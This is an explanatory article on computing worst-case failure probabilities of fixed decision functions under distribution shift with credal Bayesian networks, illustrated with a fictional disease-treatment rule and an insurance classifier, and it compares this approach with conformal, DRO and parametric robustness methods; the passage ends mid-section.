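# Worst-case guarantees for decision functions under distribution shift with credal Bayesian networks

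## What is a decision function's environment, and what changes when it shifts?

A decision function is a fixed mapping from observed inputs to an output. A trained classifier that turns medical test results into a diagnosis implements one, and so does a treatment rule written by a hospital committee. The function's environment is the process that generates both the inputs and the true outcome, and its error rate depends on both the mapping and that process. Distribution shift occurs when the data distribution in use differs from the one at training or testing. After a shift, a decision function that did well on test data can fail often, even though the function has not changed.

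One way to guard against this is to model the environment, state how far it may change, and compute an upper bound on the probability of failure within those limits. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) develops this approach for environments where the modeller knows some probabilities exactly and puts no limits on the others. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) extends it to probabilities that can lie anywhere in a stated range.

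Wang and colleagues point out that when a classifier's inputs and output are discrete, its decision function fully captures its role in decisions, whether the classifier is a random forest or a neural network. The analysis therefore does not depend on how the function was obtained. Retraining produces a new decision function, so the analyst has to recompute any guarantee.

The boundary of the environment is partly a choice. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) place it at the limit of what an organisation controls. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. The customers and their habits are part of the environment, while the data pipeline that turns activity logs into features is part of the company's system. This boundary suits a team that needs to know whom to contact when something breaks. For a guarantee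 about the decision function, the boundary has to be at the function's inputs, which makes the pipeline part of the environment too, because a failed pipeline job can shift the features even if no customer has changed behaviour.

### The environment as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph over variables (arrows that never form a loop) with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. The joint distribution of variables V1 to Vn is the product of these conditional distributions:

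P(V1, …, Vn) = P(V1 | parents of V1) × … × P(Vn | parents of Vn)

Each factor is a conditional probability table. Each row gives a variable's distribution for one setting of its parents, so a variable with no parents has a single row. The rest of the theory describes change in terms of these rows.

Wijk and colleagues use a fictional disease as their running example. A patient carries one of three strains, S = s1, s2 or s3, which nobody can observe directly. Only s3 is severe enough to need an expensive treatment. Doctors see a test result R, positive or negative, and symptoms V, present or absent. Arrows run from S to R and from S to V, so the environment's distribution is P(S) × P(R | S) × P(V | S). These are the probabilities:

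| | Strain s1 | Strain s2 | Strain s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test R is positive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Symptoms V appear | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each entry fixes one row of the network. For example, the 0.95 stands for the row of R given s1, which puts 0.95 on a positive result and 0.05 on a negative one. The environment has seven rows, one for S, three for R and three for V. The lack of an arrow between R and V is a substantive assumption that, once the strain is known, the test result gives no further information about the symptoms.

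The row for S is still missing. Wijk and colleagues want the rule to be usable wherever the prevalence of s3 is at most 0.1, and they don't specify the split between the two mild strains, s1 and s2. The hand calculations set s3 to 0.1 and use an illustrative split of 0.5 for s1 and 0.4 for s2.

The decision rule calls for treatment when R and V agree, so either the test is positive and symptoms are present, or the test is negative and there are none. In the table, strain s1 typically gives a positive test without symptoms, and s2 gives symptoms with a negative test. Disagreement between R and V therefore points to a mild strain, which is why the rule treats even symptomless patients with a negative test. R and V agree with probability 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23 under s1, 0.23 under s2, and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 under s3, so the rule does respond to the strain, though crudely.

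### The decision function as one more node

So far the network describes patients and tests but not decisions. Wang and colleagues add a node for the decision function's output and call the result an augmented network. The new node's parents are the function's inputs. For each setting x of the inputs, the node has a row that assigns probability 1 to the output F(x) and 0 to every other output. In the treatment example, the added node is T, and its parents are R and V. It has four rows, two with probability 1 on treatment and two with probability 1 on no treatment.

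This lets us treat an error as an ordinary event whose probability the network determines. A false negative is the event that the true outcome is positive and the output is negative. In the treatment example, the false negative that matters is a missed treatment, where S = s3 and T = no treatment. This is the failure event, whose probability an analyst wants to bound. It can happen in two ways.

- The patient has s3, tests positive and has no symptoms: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02.
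- The patient has s3, tests negative and has symptoms: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03.

In both cases T's row gives "no treatment" with probability 1, so the probability of a missed treatment is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The opposite error, treating someone with a mild strain, has probability 0.9 × 0.23 = 0.207, regardless of how the mild cases divide between s1 and s2.

The figure of 0.05 is the share of all patients who both have the severe strain and go untreated. Among patients who have the severe strain, the rule leaves half untreated. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier's false positive rate as a joint probability of this kind, whereas in medical statistics "rate" usually means the conditional probability. A joint probability can be small because the rule is good or because the disease is rare, and here it is mostly because the disease is rare.

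Giving the added node no children is a simplification, because it assumes that nothing in the environment responds to the decision. Leest and colleagues note that a company's outreach decisions affect which customers appear in the data for its later models, and drivers may change their habits to suit an insurer's formula. Wang and colleagues treat such reactions as changes to the environment's rows and hold the decision function fixed.

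### Three kinds of shift, row by row

A change in how often each outcome occurs is called label shift, prior probability shift or prevalence shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define it as a change in the outcome's distribution while the distribution of the inputs given the outcome stays the same, and they consider it natural for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures, demographic change and new clinical practice as causes of changes in prevalence. In the treatment network, all of these change only the row of S and leave the other six rows as they were. If the prevalence of s3 drops from 0.1 to 0.02, the probability of a missed treatment drops from 0.05 to 0.01.

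That single change also alters what a doctor should infer from the inputs. With the illustrative prevalences above, a patient with a positive test and symptoms has s3 with a probability of about 21%. If the prevalences of s1, s2 and s3 are instead 0.54, 0.44 and 0.02, that probability falls to about 5%. Someone who monitors only the probability of the outcome given the inputs would conclude that the relationship between findings and disease has changed, although the test and the disease behave as before. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) object to the usual definitions of drift because a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcome does not show which part of the process has changed.

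Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the probability of the outcome given the inputs stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming it where the inputs cause the outcome. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations are at different altitudes in the two countries, so their data differ, but the expected temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same. In a network with an arrow from altitude to temperature, only the distribution of altitude changes.

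The treatment network has no such row, because both inputs are effects of the strain. A pure covariate shift is still mathematically possible. But for positive tests to become more common while the probability of each strain given the findings stays the same, the row of S and all three rows of R would have to change together in exactly the right proportions, and nothing in the example would cause this. Whether covariate shift is a sensible assumption therefore depends on the direction of the network's arrows.

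The remaining kind of shift is a change in a mechanism, the way a variable depends on its parents. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions a pattern of patchy opacity on chest X-rays that might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In the treatment network, suppose s3 mutates so that the test detects it with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5. This changes only the row of R given s3, not the prevalence of any strain. The probability of a missed treatment becomes 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.056.

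Real shifts can combine several kinds. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) reports that label shift and covariate shift are arguably the most popular assumptions, but that critics find them insufficient for common tasks. It studies a broader class that covers both. A mixed shift can still be described by which rows change, and it changes more of them.

Two complications remain: hidden common causes and new arrows in the graph. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mainly to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, although the treatment works as before for a patient of given severity. A network that includes severity needs only one changed row to represent this, but without severity the rows for recovery given treatment appear to change for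 no reason, and a modeller who wants to stay safe has to allow for that change. Barboza and colleagues also give an example of a new arrow, in which demand for a product depends on its price until a policy change makes it depend on a tax as well. Each of demand's old rows then splits into several, one for each level of the tax. Wang and colleagues cover such cases with "structural interventions", which change a variable's parents as well as its rows.

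### Interventions as replaced rows

Every shift on a fixed graph has the form of a causal intervention, which replaces some of the network's rows and leaves the rest unchanged. Wang and colleagues use the term for natural changes, such as a move to another country, as well as an adversary's deliberate changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives the corresponding formula for the new joint distribution, which is the old product with the altered variable's factor replaced and every other factor unchanged.

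An intervention may be hard or soft. A hard intervention forces a variable to one value whatever the values of its parents, which removes the arrows into it. A soft intervention keeps the parents and changes the probabilities, as the mutation of s3 did. Suppose a faulty machine reports every test as positive, which is a hard intervention. All three rows of R now put probability 1 on "positive", and the rule reduces to treating everyone with symptoms. The probability of a missed treatment falls from 0.05 to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the rule looks safer if missed treatments are the only failure event counted. But the probability of unneeded treatment roughly doubles, from 0.207 to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.42.

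The same case shows the difference between observing and intervening. A positive result from a working machine raises the probability of s1 from 0.5 to about 0.87. If someone tampers with the machine so that it always prints "positive", the result gives no evidence about the strain, and the probability of s1 stays at 0.5. The row of S does not change, because tampering with a test does not affect who is infected.

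A modeller who changes some rows and holds the others fixed relies on what Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that a change to one mechanism does not change the others. Wang and colleagues build on it with the example of an insurer that lowers premiums for drivers who have taken a driving class. More risk-seeking drivers will then sign up for the class, so the rows that link risk aversion to classes will change, but there is no particular reason to expect a change in the distribution of risk aversion or in how accidents happen. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that small shifts tend to affect only a few mechanisms. This is plausible, but it describes what usually happens, so a worst-case analysis that relies on it must say so.

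The principle also assumes that the arrows point from cause to effect. A network with an arrow from temperature to altitude can fit the Austrian data as well as one with the arrow reversed, but a move to Switzerland would change both its row for temperature and its rows for altitude given temperature. A modeller who trusted that graph and held some of its rows fixed would rule out changes that really occur, and could not detect the mistake from the Austrian data alone. The direction of the arrows has to come from knowledge of the subject, experiments or further assumptions.

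Every calculation above used exact numbers for the changed rows, but nobody knows those numbers before a shift. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, any of which may be the true one. A credal Bayesian network gives each row its own credal set instead of fixed numbers. The modeller can then search a family of environments for the one in which the decision function fails most often. For example, the family could include every mix of strains with s3 at 0.1 or below and allow each symptom probability to vary within an interval.

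## Why is test accuracy not enough, and what do other guarantees cover?

In a case study by Wang and colleagues, an insurance company wants to predict which customers will have high medical costs after an accident, meaning more than a thousand per claim. It fits a naive Bayes classifier to its historical data, using the customer's age, recorded driving history and car model as inputs. This simple model treats the inputs as independent of one another once the outcome is known. The failure event is a false negative, where the classifier predicts low costs but the company has to pay high ones. The environment is a standard Bayesian network of car insurance in which 7.2% of customers have high costs. False negatives make up 2.5% of all cases, so the classifier misses about a third of the high-cost customers.

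A large test set from the same historical data would confirm the 2.5%. But the company uses the predictions to set premiums, which gives customers a reason to change the classifier's inputs. They may hide past accidents or choose a different car. They may also change the cushioning, the protection inside the car, which is not one of the inputs. Wang and colleagues' algorithm computes guaranteed upper bounds for every combination of these changes, covering all possible new rows for the variables concerned.

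| What customers can change | False negatives, at most | High-cost customers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Car model | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| Driving history and car model | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Driving history and cushioning | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Car model and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The two columns agree wherever customers can alter their driving history. Wang and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the classifier, which predicts low costs whenever the recorded history is "None", regardless of age and car. If every customer reports "None", the classifier misses every high-cost customer. Driving history has no causal effect on medical costs in this network, so changing the record leaves the share of high-cost customers at 7.2%. The bound of 7.2% is exact because customers could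 reach it by all reporting "None".

Cushioning, by contrast, doesn't affect the classifier's inputs. Worse cushioning makes high medical costs more common, and the classifier misses some of the additional cases. A company that monitored only the inputs would see no change.

A change in car model alone raises the bound on false negatives by 3.2 percentage points, and a change in cushioning alone raises it by 3.6, but both together raise it by 10.5, more than the sum of the two. These are upper bounds, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that testing one change at a time can badly understate the risk.

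### Which distributions does each guarantee cover?

The figures of 2.5% and 13.9% are both correct for the same classifier, but they cover different sets of distributions. Other guarantees for predictors also differ in which distributions they cover.

| Method | Distributions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data | The one that produced the test data | An estimate with sampling error |
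| Conformal and selective-prediction certificates | The one that produced the calibration data | A limit on the error rate, on average or with a stated confidence |
| Verification against input perturbations | None as such: it covers single inputs and their neighbours | A proof that the prediction stays the same |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | All those within a fixed distance of the training distribution | The worst expected loss, or a predictor that minimises it |
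| Parametric robustness sets | Limited changes to chosen mechanisms | An estimate of the worst expected loss |
| Sensitivity analysis | Usually small changes to a network's parameters | The effect on one probability |
| Recent causal certificates | Limited changes to a trusted causal model | An interval for a causal effect |
| Credal Bayesian networks | All those the credal sets allow | An upper bound on the failure probability |

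### Certificates for an unchanged distribution

Conformal methods use a calibration sample, labelled examples kept apart from training, to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies one to medical summaries written by a language model. The system flags doubtful sentences for a clinician to check. It limits to 15% the probability that a document contains an unsupported sentence that was not flagged, and on five datasets the observed average was between 5.7% and 12.8%.

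This limit assumes that the documents in use come from the same population as the calibration documents. It is also an average over that population, so it isn't guaranteed for each subgroup. Suppose three quarters of documents carry a 5% risk and the rest a 45% risk, which averages to 15%. If the riskier kind grows to half of all documents, the average rises to 25%, even though the summariser and the flags work as before. Bedi and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating on local examples in each new setting.

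Separate guarantees for each subgroup would help here, but they need a lot of data. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much for selective predictors, which answer only when a confidence score is high enough and otherwise defer, for example to a human. They certify precision, the share of the given answers that are correct. With a precision target of 90%, a single group is certified if it has so few calibration errors that the chance of seeing that few would be at most 5% if the true error rate were 10%. A group without any errors needs 29 answered examples, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 examples to have a four-in-five chance of being certified. When fifty groups are certified together, each needs 450 examples for the same chance, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%, which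 is close to the 10% limit.

Priye and colleagues also tested these certificates under shift. They used a classifier that identifies what a user is requesting, where some requests are out of scope and have no correct category. In one experiment they changed only the share of out-of-scope requests, which is a label shift. At a 30% share, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data with the exact new shares raised precision to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, it answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

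The other experiment kept the distribution of inputs fixed and turned some confident correct answers into errors. This changes the mechanism that links inputs to outcomes, so unlabelled data can't reveal it. At a severity of 5%, recalibration on new labels restored precision to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, recalibration produced no certificate. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic was slow to detect such changes. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time.

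A certificate can fail after a distribution shift even if its mathematics is sound. Correcting it requires knowledge of the new environment or data from it, and such data are usually unavailable before deployment. A worst-case bound doesn't need these data, but it does need a model of the environment and limits on how that model may change.

### Small changes to single inputs

Verification against input perturbations proves that a classifier's prediction stays the same when one of its inputs changes slightly. This is useful against an attacker who can alter an input without affecting the true outcome. Wang and colleagues object that many distribution shifts also change the true outcome, and that many aren't small changes to individual inputs.

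Such a proof may reveal little about a classifier's failures. If a customer has no recorded driving history, changing their age or car model never changes the insurance classifier's prediction. These predictions count as very robust, but they are wrong for every high-cost customer in the group. Perturbing the inputs also can't represent a change in cushioning, because cushioning isn't an input.

The treatment rule from the previous section has the opposite problem. It calls for treatment when the test result and the symptoms agree, so reversing either one always reverses the decision. None of its decisions is robust to a single changed input, but it misses a needed treatment in only 5% of cases.

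### All distributions within a fixed distance

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, does cover a set of distributions. The user picks a measure of distance and a radius, and the set (often called a ball) contains every distribution within that radius of the training distribution. Most DRO work looks for a predictor with the smallest worst-case loss, but the same set can serve to evaluate a fixed one. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new distribution Q from the original P, summed over all outcomes v:

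KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(v) × ln(Q(v) / P(v))

Another is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

These sets are easy to apply because they need no causal graph, but they contain many distributions that no real process would produce. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025) gives negative ages and unrealistically large changes in outcomes as examples. Negative ages can occur in a Wasserstein ball but not in a KL ball, which only reweights values that have positive probability under P. Including unrealistic distributions makes an evaluation over the set too pessimistic.

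Suppose the analyst of the treatment network wants to cover a faulty machine that reports every test as positive. With the same illustrative prevalences as before, this fault has a KL divergence of about 1.29 from the original distribution, so the radius of the KL ball must be at least that large. The fault itself makes missed treatments slightly rarer, but the ball also contains a distribution where their probability is about 0.64. In that distribution, two thirds of patients have the severe strain and the rule leaves 97% of them untreated, which a broken machine could not cause. If the analyst instead lets the test's three rows take any values and holds the other rows fixed, the probability of a missed treatment is at most 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, reached when the test never detects the severe strain.

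*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) discusses two narrower versions of DRO. The first covers only covariate shift. It doesn't cover a hospital changing its policy on who gets a laboratory test, because that changes how likely a patient with a test order is to be sick. The second takes the worst subpopulation of a given size within each group of patients. In the paper's example, the worst 20% corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

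### Limits on chosen mechanisms

Thams and colleagues state directly which mechanisms may change and by how much. In the laboratory example, the probability that a patient gets a test depends on age and disease. A shift adds δ to its log-odds, and δ may differ between sick and healthy patients. The robustness set contains all shifts whose overall size is at most a chosen limit λ. For a single probability of 0.5, a limit of 2 allows anything from about 0.12 to 0.88.

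Finding the exact worst shift is generally hard, so they approximate the expected loss by a quadratic function of δ:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

Here g and H are the slope and curvature of the loss at the training distribution. Both can be estimated from training data alone, using covariances between the loss and the variables that shift. An efficient algorithm then finds the δ that maximises the quadratic.

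One experiment tested a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. A generative model produced the images from attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, which made it possible to simulate each shift and check the result. The set of shifts had 31 parameters and a limit of 2. Accuracy was 91.2% before the shift and averaged 87.4% under the shifts the quadratic method found. A search based on reweighted training data found weaker shifts (average accuracy 88.9%) and took about 2 seconds instead of 0.01. With a limit of 8, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered accuracy by 23% on average.

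The method estimates the worst loss but gives no guarantee. In the experiment, it erred on the safe side by slightly underestimating accuracy (86.3% against a true 87.4%), but nothing ensures that this happens elsewhere. Thams and colleagues bound the approximation error for simple shifts, but their bound depends on covariances under the shifted distributions, for which the user has no data. Hard interventions such as the faulty machine also lie outside every set of this kind, because a finite change in log-odds never moves a probability to 0 or 1.

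In return, the user has to model only the mechanisms that shift, not the images, and can treat the classifier as a black box. The method of Wang and colleagues is much more demanding because it needs a discrete Bayesian network over all the variables.

Sensitivity analysis measures how a target probability in such a network responds to changes in the network's parameters. If the test detects the severe strain with probability p, the probability of a missed treatment is 0.1 × (0.4p + 0.6(1 − p)) = 0.06 − 0.02p. This is linear in p, so the worst value is always at one end of p's range. But when several tables change together, their parameters are multiplied together and the number of combinations grows quickly. Wang and colleagues consider changes to six variables of the insurance network, with 248 parameters. They estimate that a worst-case analysis by the established sensitivity method of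 Chan and Darwiche would need about ten million passes through a circuit. Their own algorithm needs one pass through a circuit about five times as large.

Two recent causal methods also work with sets of mechanisms. Avery and colleagues evaluate treatment policies with equations whose coefficients may lie anywhere within set ranges. To find these ranges, they fit the equations separately to parts of the data, such as different cities, and take the smallest and largest value of each coefficient. An optimiser then searches the ranges for the worst expected outcome. The ranges resemble a credal set and share its weakness, since the coefficients for a new city may fall outside them.

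Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, bound the effect of an intervention in a population that nobody has sampled yet. In one example, a hospital network has tested a respiratory therapy in a city and wants to use it in a rural region. They treat the causal model of the city as correct, allow limited changes in some mechanisms and in the background conditions, and derive an interval that contains the effect in every region within those limits. In their experiments, the intervals contained the true effect when the limits were wide enough to include the actual shift. The general interval was sometimes too wide to be informative, and then only a version that assumed a direction and size for the shift was useful. Like Wang and colleagues, they derive a guarantee from a trusted model and limits on change, but an interval for a treatment's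 effect doesn't bound how often a given decision function fails.

### Credal predictors are a different use of credal sets

A credal Bayesian network describes the environment, but the word "credal" is also applied to predictors. A credal predictor outputs a set of distributions over the possible outcomes for each input, instead of a single distribution. The set represents uncertainty about the predicted probabilities.

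In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) build a credal predictor from the training examples near each new input. They weight these examples by similarity, sum the weights to measure the total evidence, and estimate the outcome's distribution from the weighted examples. They then derive the credal set from a KL ball around this estimate, with a radius inversely proportional to the evidence. When they corrupted images of blood cells more severely, accuracy fell and the credal sets grew, while those of competing methods barely grew.

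A predictor like this can choose cautiously. In a simulated driving task, a short route crossed hazardous cells and ended in a crash about 27% of the time. An agent that relied on point estimates took the short route whenever its data contained no crashes, even though it was trying to avoid bad outcomes. The agent with credal sets always took the detour and never crashed. This is good evidence that the sets help when data are scarce, though the task is small. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can have formal guarantees.

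Even with such guarantees, a credal predictor would not replace a model of the environment. For example, a customer who hides past accidents looks just like the many honest customers in the training data who had none. The predictor has plenty of data near that input, so its credal set is narrow, even though the link between the record and the customer's real history has changed. An analyst can still use the two kinds of credal set together, because a credal predictor with a fixed decision rule is a decision function. If its inputs are discrete, the analyst can bound its failure probability as for any other decision function.

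### Is the worst case worth knowing?

Critics of worst-case analysis say that it is too pessimistic, and the insurance bound of 13.9% gives them some support. The rate would get near 13.9% only if customers hid their accidents and also chose the cars and cushioning that make high medical costs most likely. Customers have a motive to hide accidents, because this lowers their premiums. But worse cushioning makes them less safe and doesn't lower their premiums, because the classifier doesn't use cushioning as an input. A company that set aside money for a rate of 13.9% would probably set aside far too much.

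Pessimism can also produce poor predictors. Thams and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts disease from age alone, without using any information about laboratory tests. Changes in testing policy cannot affect its performance, but it leaves useful information unused under every policy. Löhr and colleagues describe an even more extreme case, the minimax rule, which minimises the loss from the worst possible outcome regardless of how likely that outcome is.

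One alternative to a worst-case guarantee is to give each possible environment a probability and report the average failure rate. This uses more information than a worst case when there are good records of past shifts. But an insurer about to introduce a new premium policy has no record of how customers respond to it, so the probabilities would be largely guesswork. An average can also look acceptable when the function fails badly in one environment.

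A more serious objection is that the result depends on which changes somebody chose to include in the set. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case evaluation can create false confidence if the set leaves out important changes. For example, an insurer who considered only changes of car model would have reported a worst-case false negative rate of 5.7%, but hidden accidents alone can raise the rate to 7.2%.

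However, every guarantee discussed here depends on a chosen set of distributions. Test accuracy depends on the narrowest possible set, a single distribution, and people who report it seldom say so. A causal model at least makes the choice explicit, so an expert can dispute individual limits. It also makes the guarantee less pessimistic. In the treatment example, knowing that only the test could fail lowered the worst case from 0.64 to 0.06. Avery and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" problem, since a tighter result requires knowledge of the domain.

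Bounding the failures of a fixed decision function can expose a weakness without committing anyone to a cautious function. In the insurance example, it exposed a weakness in how the classifier treats customers with no recorded history. The company can fix that without believing that every customer will lie.

Worst-case analysis is most convincing when the bound is low, because the function is safe in every environment in the set, however likely the worst one is. A high bound is harder to interpret, because the dangerous environment may be implausible or the algorithm may have overestimated the true maximum. For the insurer, the figure to act on first is 7.2%, since customers can produce it just by hiding their accidents and have a reason to do so.

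## How is uncertainty about the environment written as credal sets?

For the insurance network, Wang and colleagues treated each row as either exactly known or completely free, but most knowledge lies somewhere in between. A doctor may be confident that between 40% and 80% of patients with the severe strain show symptoms, without knowing the exact share. A credal set lets the modeller specify this range for a row without assuming anything more.

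Take a variable with m possible values. A distribution for it is a list of m non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and a credal set K is a set of such lists. Every event A then has a lower and an upper probability:

lower P(A) = the smallest p(A) over all p in K

upper P(A) = the largest p(A) over all p in K

Most authors also require K to be closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. Including these averages doesn't change the worst case, because an average of two distributions never gives an event a higher probability than the larger of the two probabilities they assign it.

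*Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2013) traces the study of general credal sets to the philosopher Isaac Levi and to Giron and Rios. Levi set out his theory in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). The statistician Peter Walley developed the mathematics of lower and upper probabilities in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

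*Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) builds on "quasi-Bayesian" theory, in which a credal set represents a person's beliefs, without assuming that one of its members is the true distribution. A robustness guarantee does assume that the row has one true distribution, which the modeller doesn't know, and the guarantee holds if that distribution is in the set.

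### Vertices and inequalities

A modeller can describe a credal set by its corners or by the constraints that its members satisfy. In the treatment example, write p1, p2 and p3 for the prevalences of the three strains. The set for the strain's row is then

p1, p2, p3 ≥ 0,  p1 + p2 + p3 = 1,  p3 ≤ 0.1

These constraints describe a quadrilateral with vertices (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.9, 0.1). Every other member is a weighted average of the vertices. For example, the illustrative split from the earlier calculations, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), is five ninths of (0.9, 0, 0.1) plus four ninths of (0, 0.9, 0.1).

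*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (De Bock, 2017) explains that a credal set has finitely many vertices exactly when finitely many linear inequalities can describe it. Converting between vertices and inequalities can take exponential time, but it tends to be feasible for the small credal sets of single rows. Vertices are useful because at least one of the worst environments has a vertex in every row. This follows because the probability of a failure event is linear in each row while the other rows stay fixed, and a linear function on a credal set with finitely many vertices reaches its maximum at one of them.

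*Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) notes that for a variable with two values, such as the presence of symptoms, a probability interval for either value can describe any credal set, with at most two vertices. With three or more values, intervals can lose information. Suppose epidemiologists know that strain s1 is at least as common as s2, and that s3 has a probability of at most 0.1. Then p1 ranges from 0.45 to 1, p2 from 0 to 0.5 and p3 from 0 to 0.1. These intervals also admit (0.45, 0.5, 0.05), an environment the epidemiologists have ruled out because it makes s2 more common than s1.

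### One set for each row

The overall parameter set C of a credal Bayesian network is the product of its rows' credal sets:

C = product of C(V | u) over all variables V and all settings u of V's parents

In the product, any member of one row's set may occur with any member of another's. Wijk and colleagues fill in the treatment example as follows.

| Row | Credal set | Vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Strain S | All distributions with s3 at most 0.1 | 4 |
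| Positive test R given s1, s2, s3 | Exactly 0.95, 0.05, 0.5 | 1 each |
| Symptoms V given s1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 2 |
| Symptoms V given s2 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 2 |
| Symptoms V given s3 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 2 |
| Treatment T given R and V (four rows) | Exactly as the decision rule prescribes | 1 each |

The decision function's rows are always exact, because the analyst knows the function. This leaves 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations of vertices. Each additional uncertain row multiplies this number, so exact methods soon require a lot of computation.

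Wijk and colleagues take the product form from Fabio Cozman's *Credal Networks* (2000) and mention that it is called the "strong extension". De Bock distinguishes the strong extension from the closely related complete extension. The complete extension contains every Bayesian network whose rows lie in their sets. The strong extension is the convex hull of the complete extension, so it also contains averages of those networks.

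Two unconnected coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4, illustrate the difference between the complete and strong extensions. In an equal mixture of a network where both probabilities are 1/4 and one where both are 3/4, each coin lands heads with probability 1/2, but both land heads with probability 5/16 instead of 1/4. The coins are therefore not independent in the mixture, so it belongs only to the strong extension. De Bock prefers the complete extension because it has a clear meaning, namely that one Bayesian network is correct but its parameters are uncertain. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon proved in 1998 that the choice makes no difference for most bounds of interest.

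The equivalence is useful when several hospitals, each with its own environment within the family, adopt the treatment rule. Their pooled patients may not fit any single network in the family, but the pooled failure probability is an average of the hospitals' failure probabilities, so a bound that holds for each hospital also holds for the pool.

### Where the sets come from

A set with one member means that the modeller knows the row exactly. Wijk and colleagues assume this for the test, which they imagine to be very well understood. At the other extreme, a set containing every distribution represents an intervention whose result could be anything.

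The strain's row limits the prevalence of s3, the severe strain, to 0.1. Doctors would use the rule in many places and at many times, which is a reason to leave the row completely free, but a free row would include a population where everyone has the severe strain, and the rule would miss half of them. The limit is a condition of use, not an estimate from data, so a health service that relies on the guarantee has to check that the prevalence of s3 is at most 0.1 wherever it applies the rule.

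Experts can supply a range directly. If they disagree, Cozman suggests treating each expert's distribution as a candidate. Three experts who put the frequency of symptoms at 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7 give an interval from 0.45 to 0.7. De Bock also mentions neighbourhood models, which start from a best guess and add all distributions close to it. One such model mixes 80% of the best guess with 20% of any distribution, so a best guess of 0.6 becomes an interval from 0.48 to 0.68.

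Expert knowledge and data can also disagree. *Belief Updating and Learning in Semi-Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2012) combines the two by using an expert's qualitative statements to restrict a set of prior distributions, which the data then update. In one of its examples, the counts suggest that the expert may have made a mistake, which expert ranges alone would not reveal.

Some sets remain wide however much data there is, because the data can't identify a hidden cause. Wijk and colleagues mention this use of credal networks and refer to work by Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020). A simple illustration is a randomised trial in which 70% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover. Suppose each patient has one of four hidden types: they always recover, never recover, recover only with treatment or recover only without it. The trial fixes two sums:

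always + only with treatment = 0.7

always + only without treatment = 0.4

Many distributions of the types satisfy both equations. As the share that always recovers rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the share that recovers only with treatment falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The credal set for the hidden type is therefore a line segment between two vertices. A larger trial would only measure the two sums more precisely, whereas more data in the treatment example would narrow the uncertainty about symptoms.

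### From counts to intervals

Suppose a study finds that 12 of 40 patients with the same confirmed strain had symptoms. The observed share is 0.3, but the true probability of symptoms could be higher or lower. Two common methods give very different intervals for that probability.

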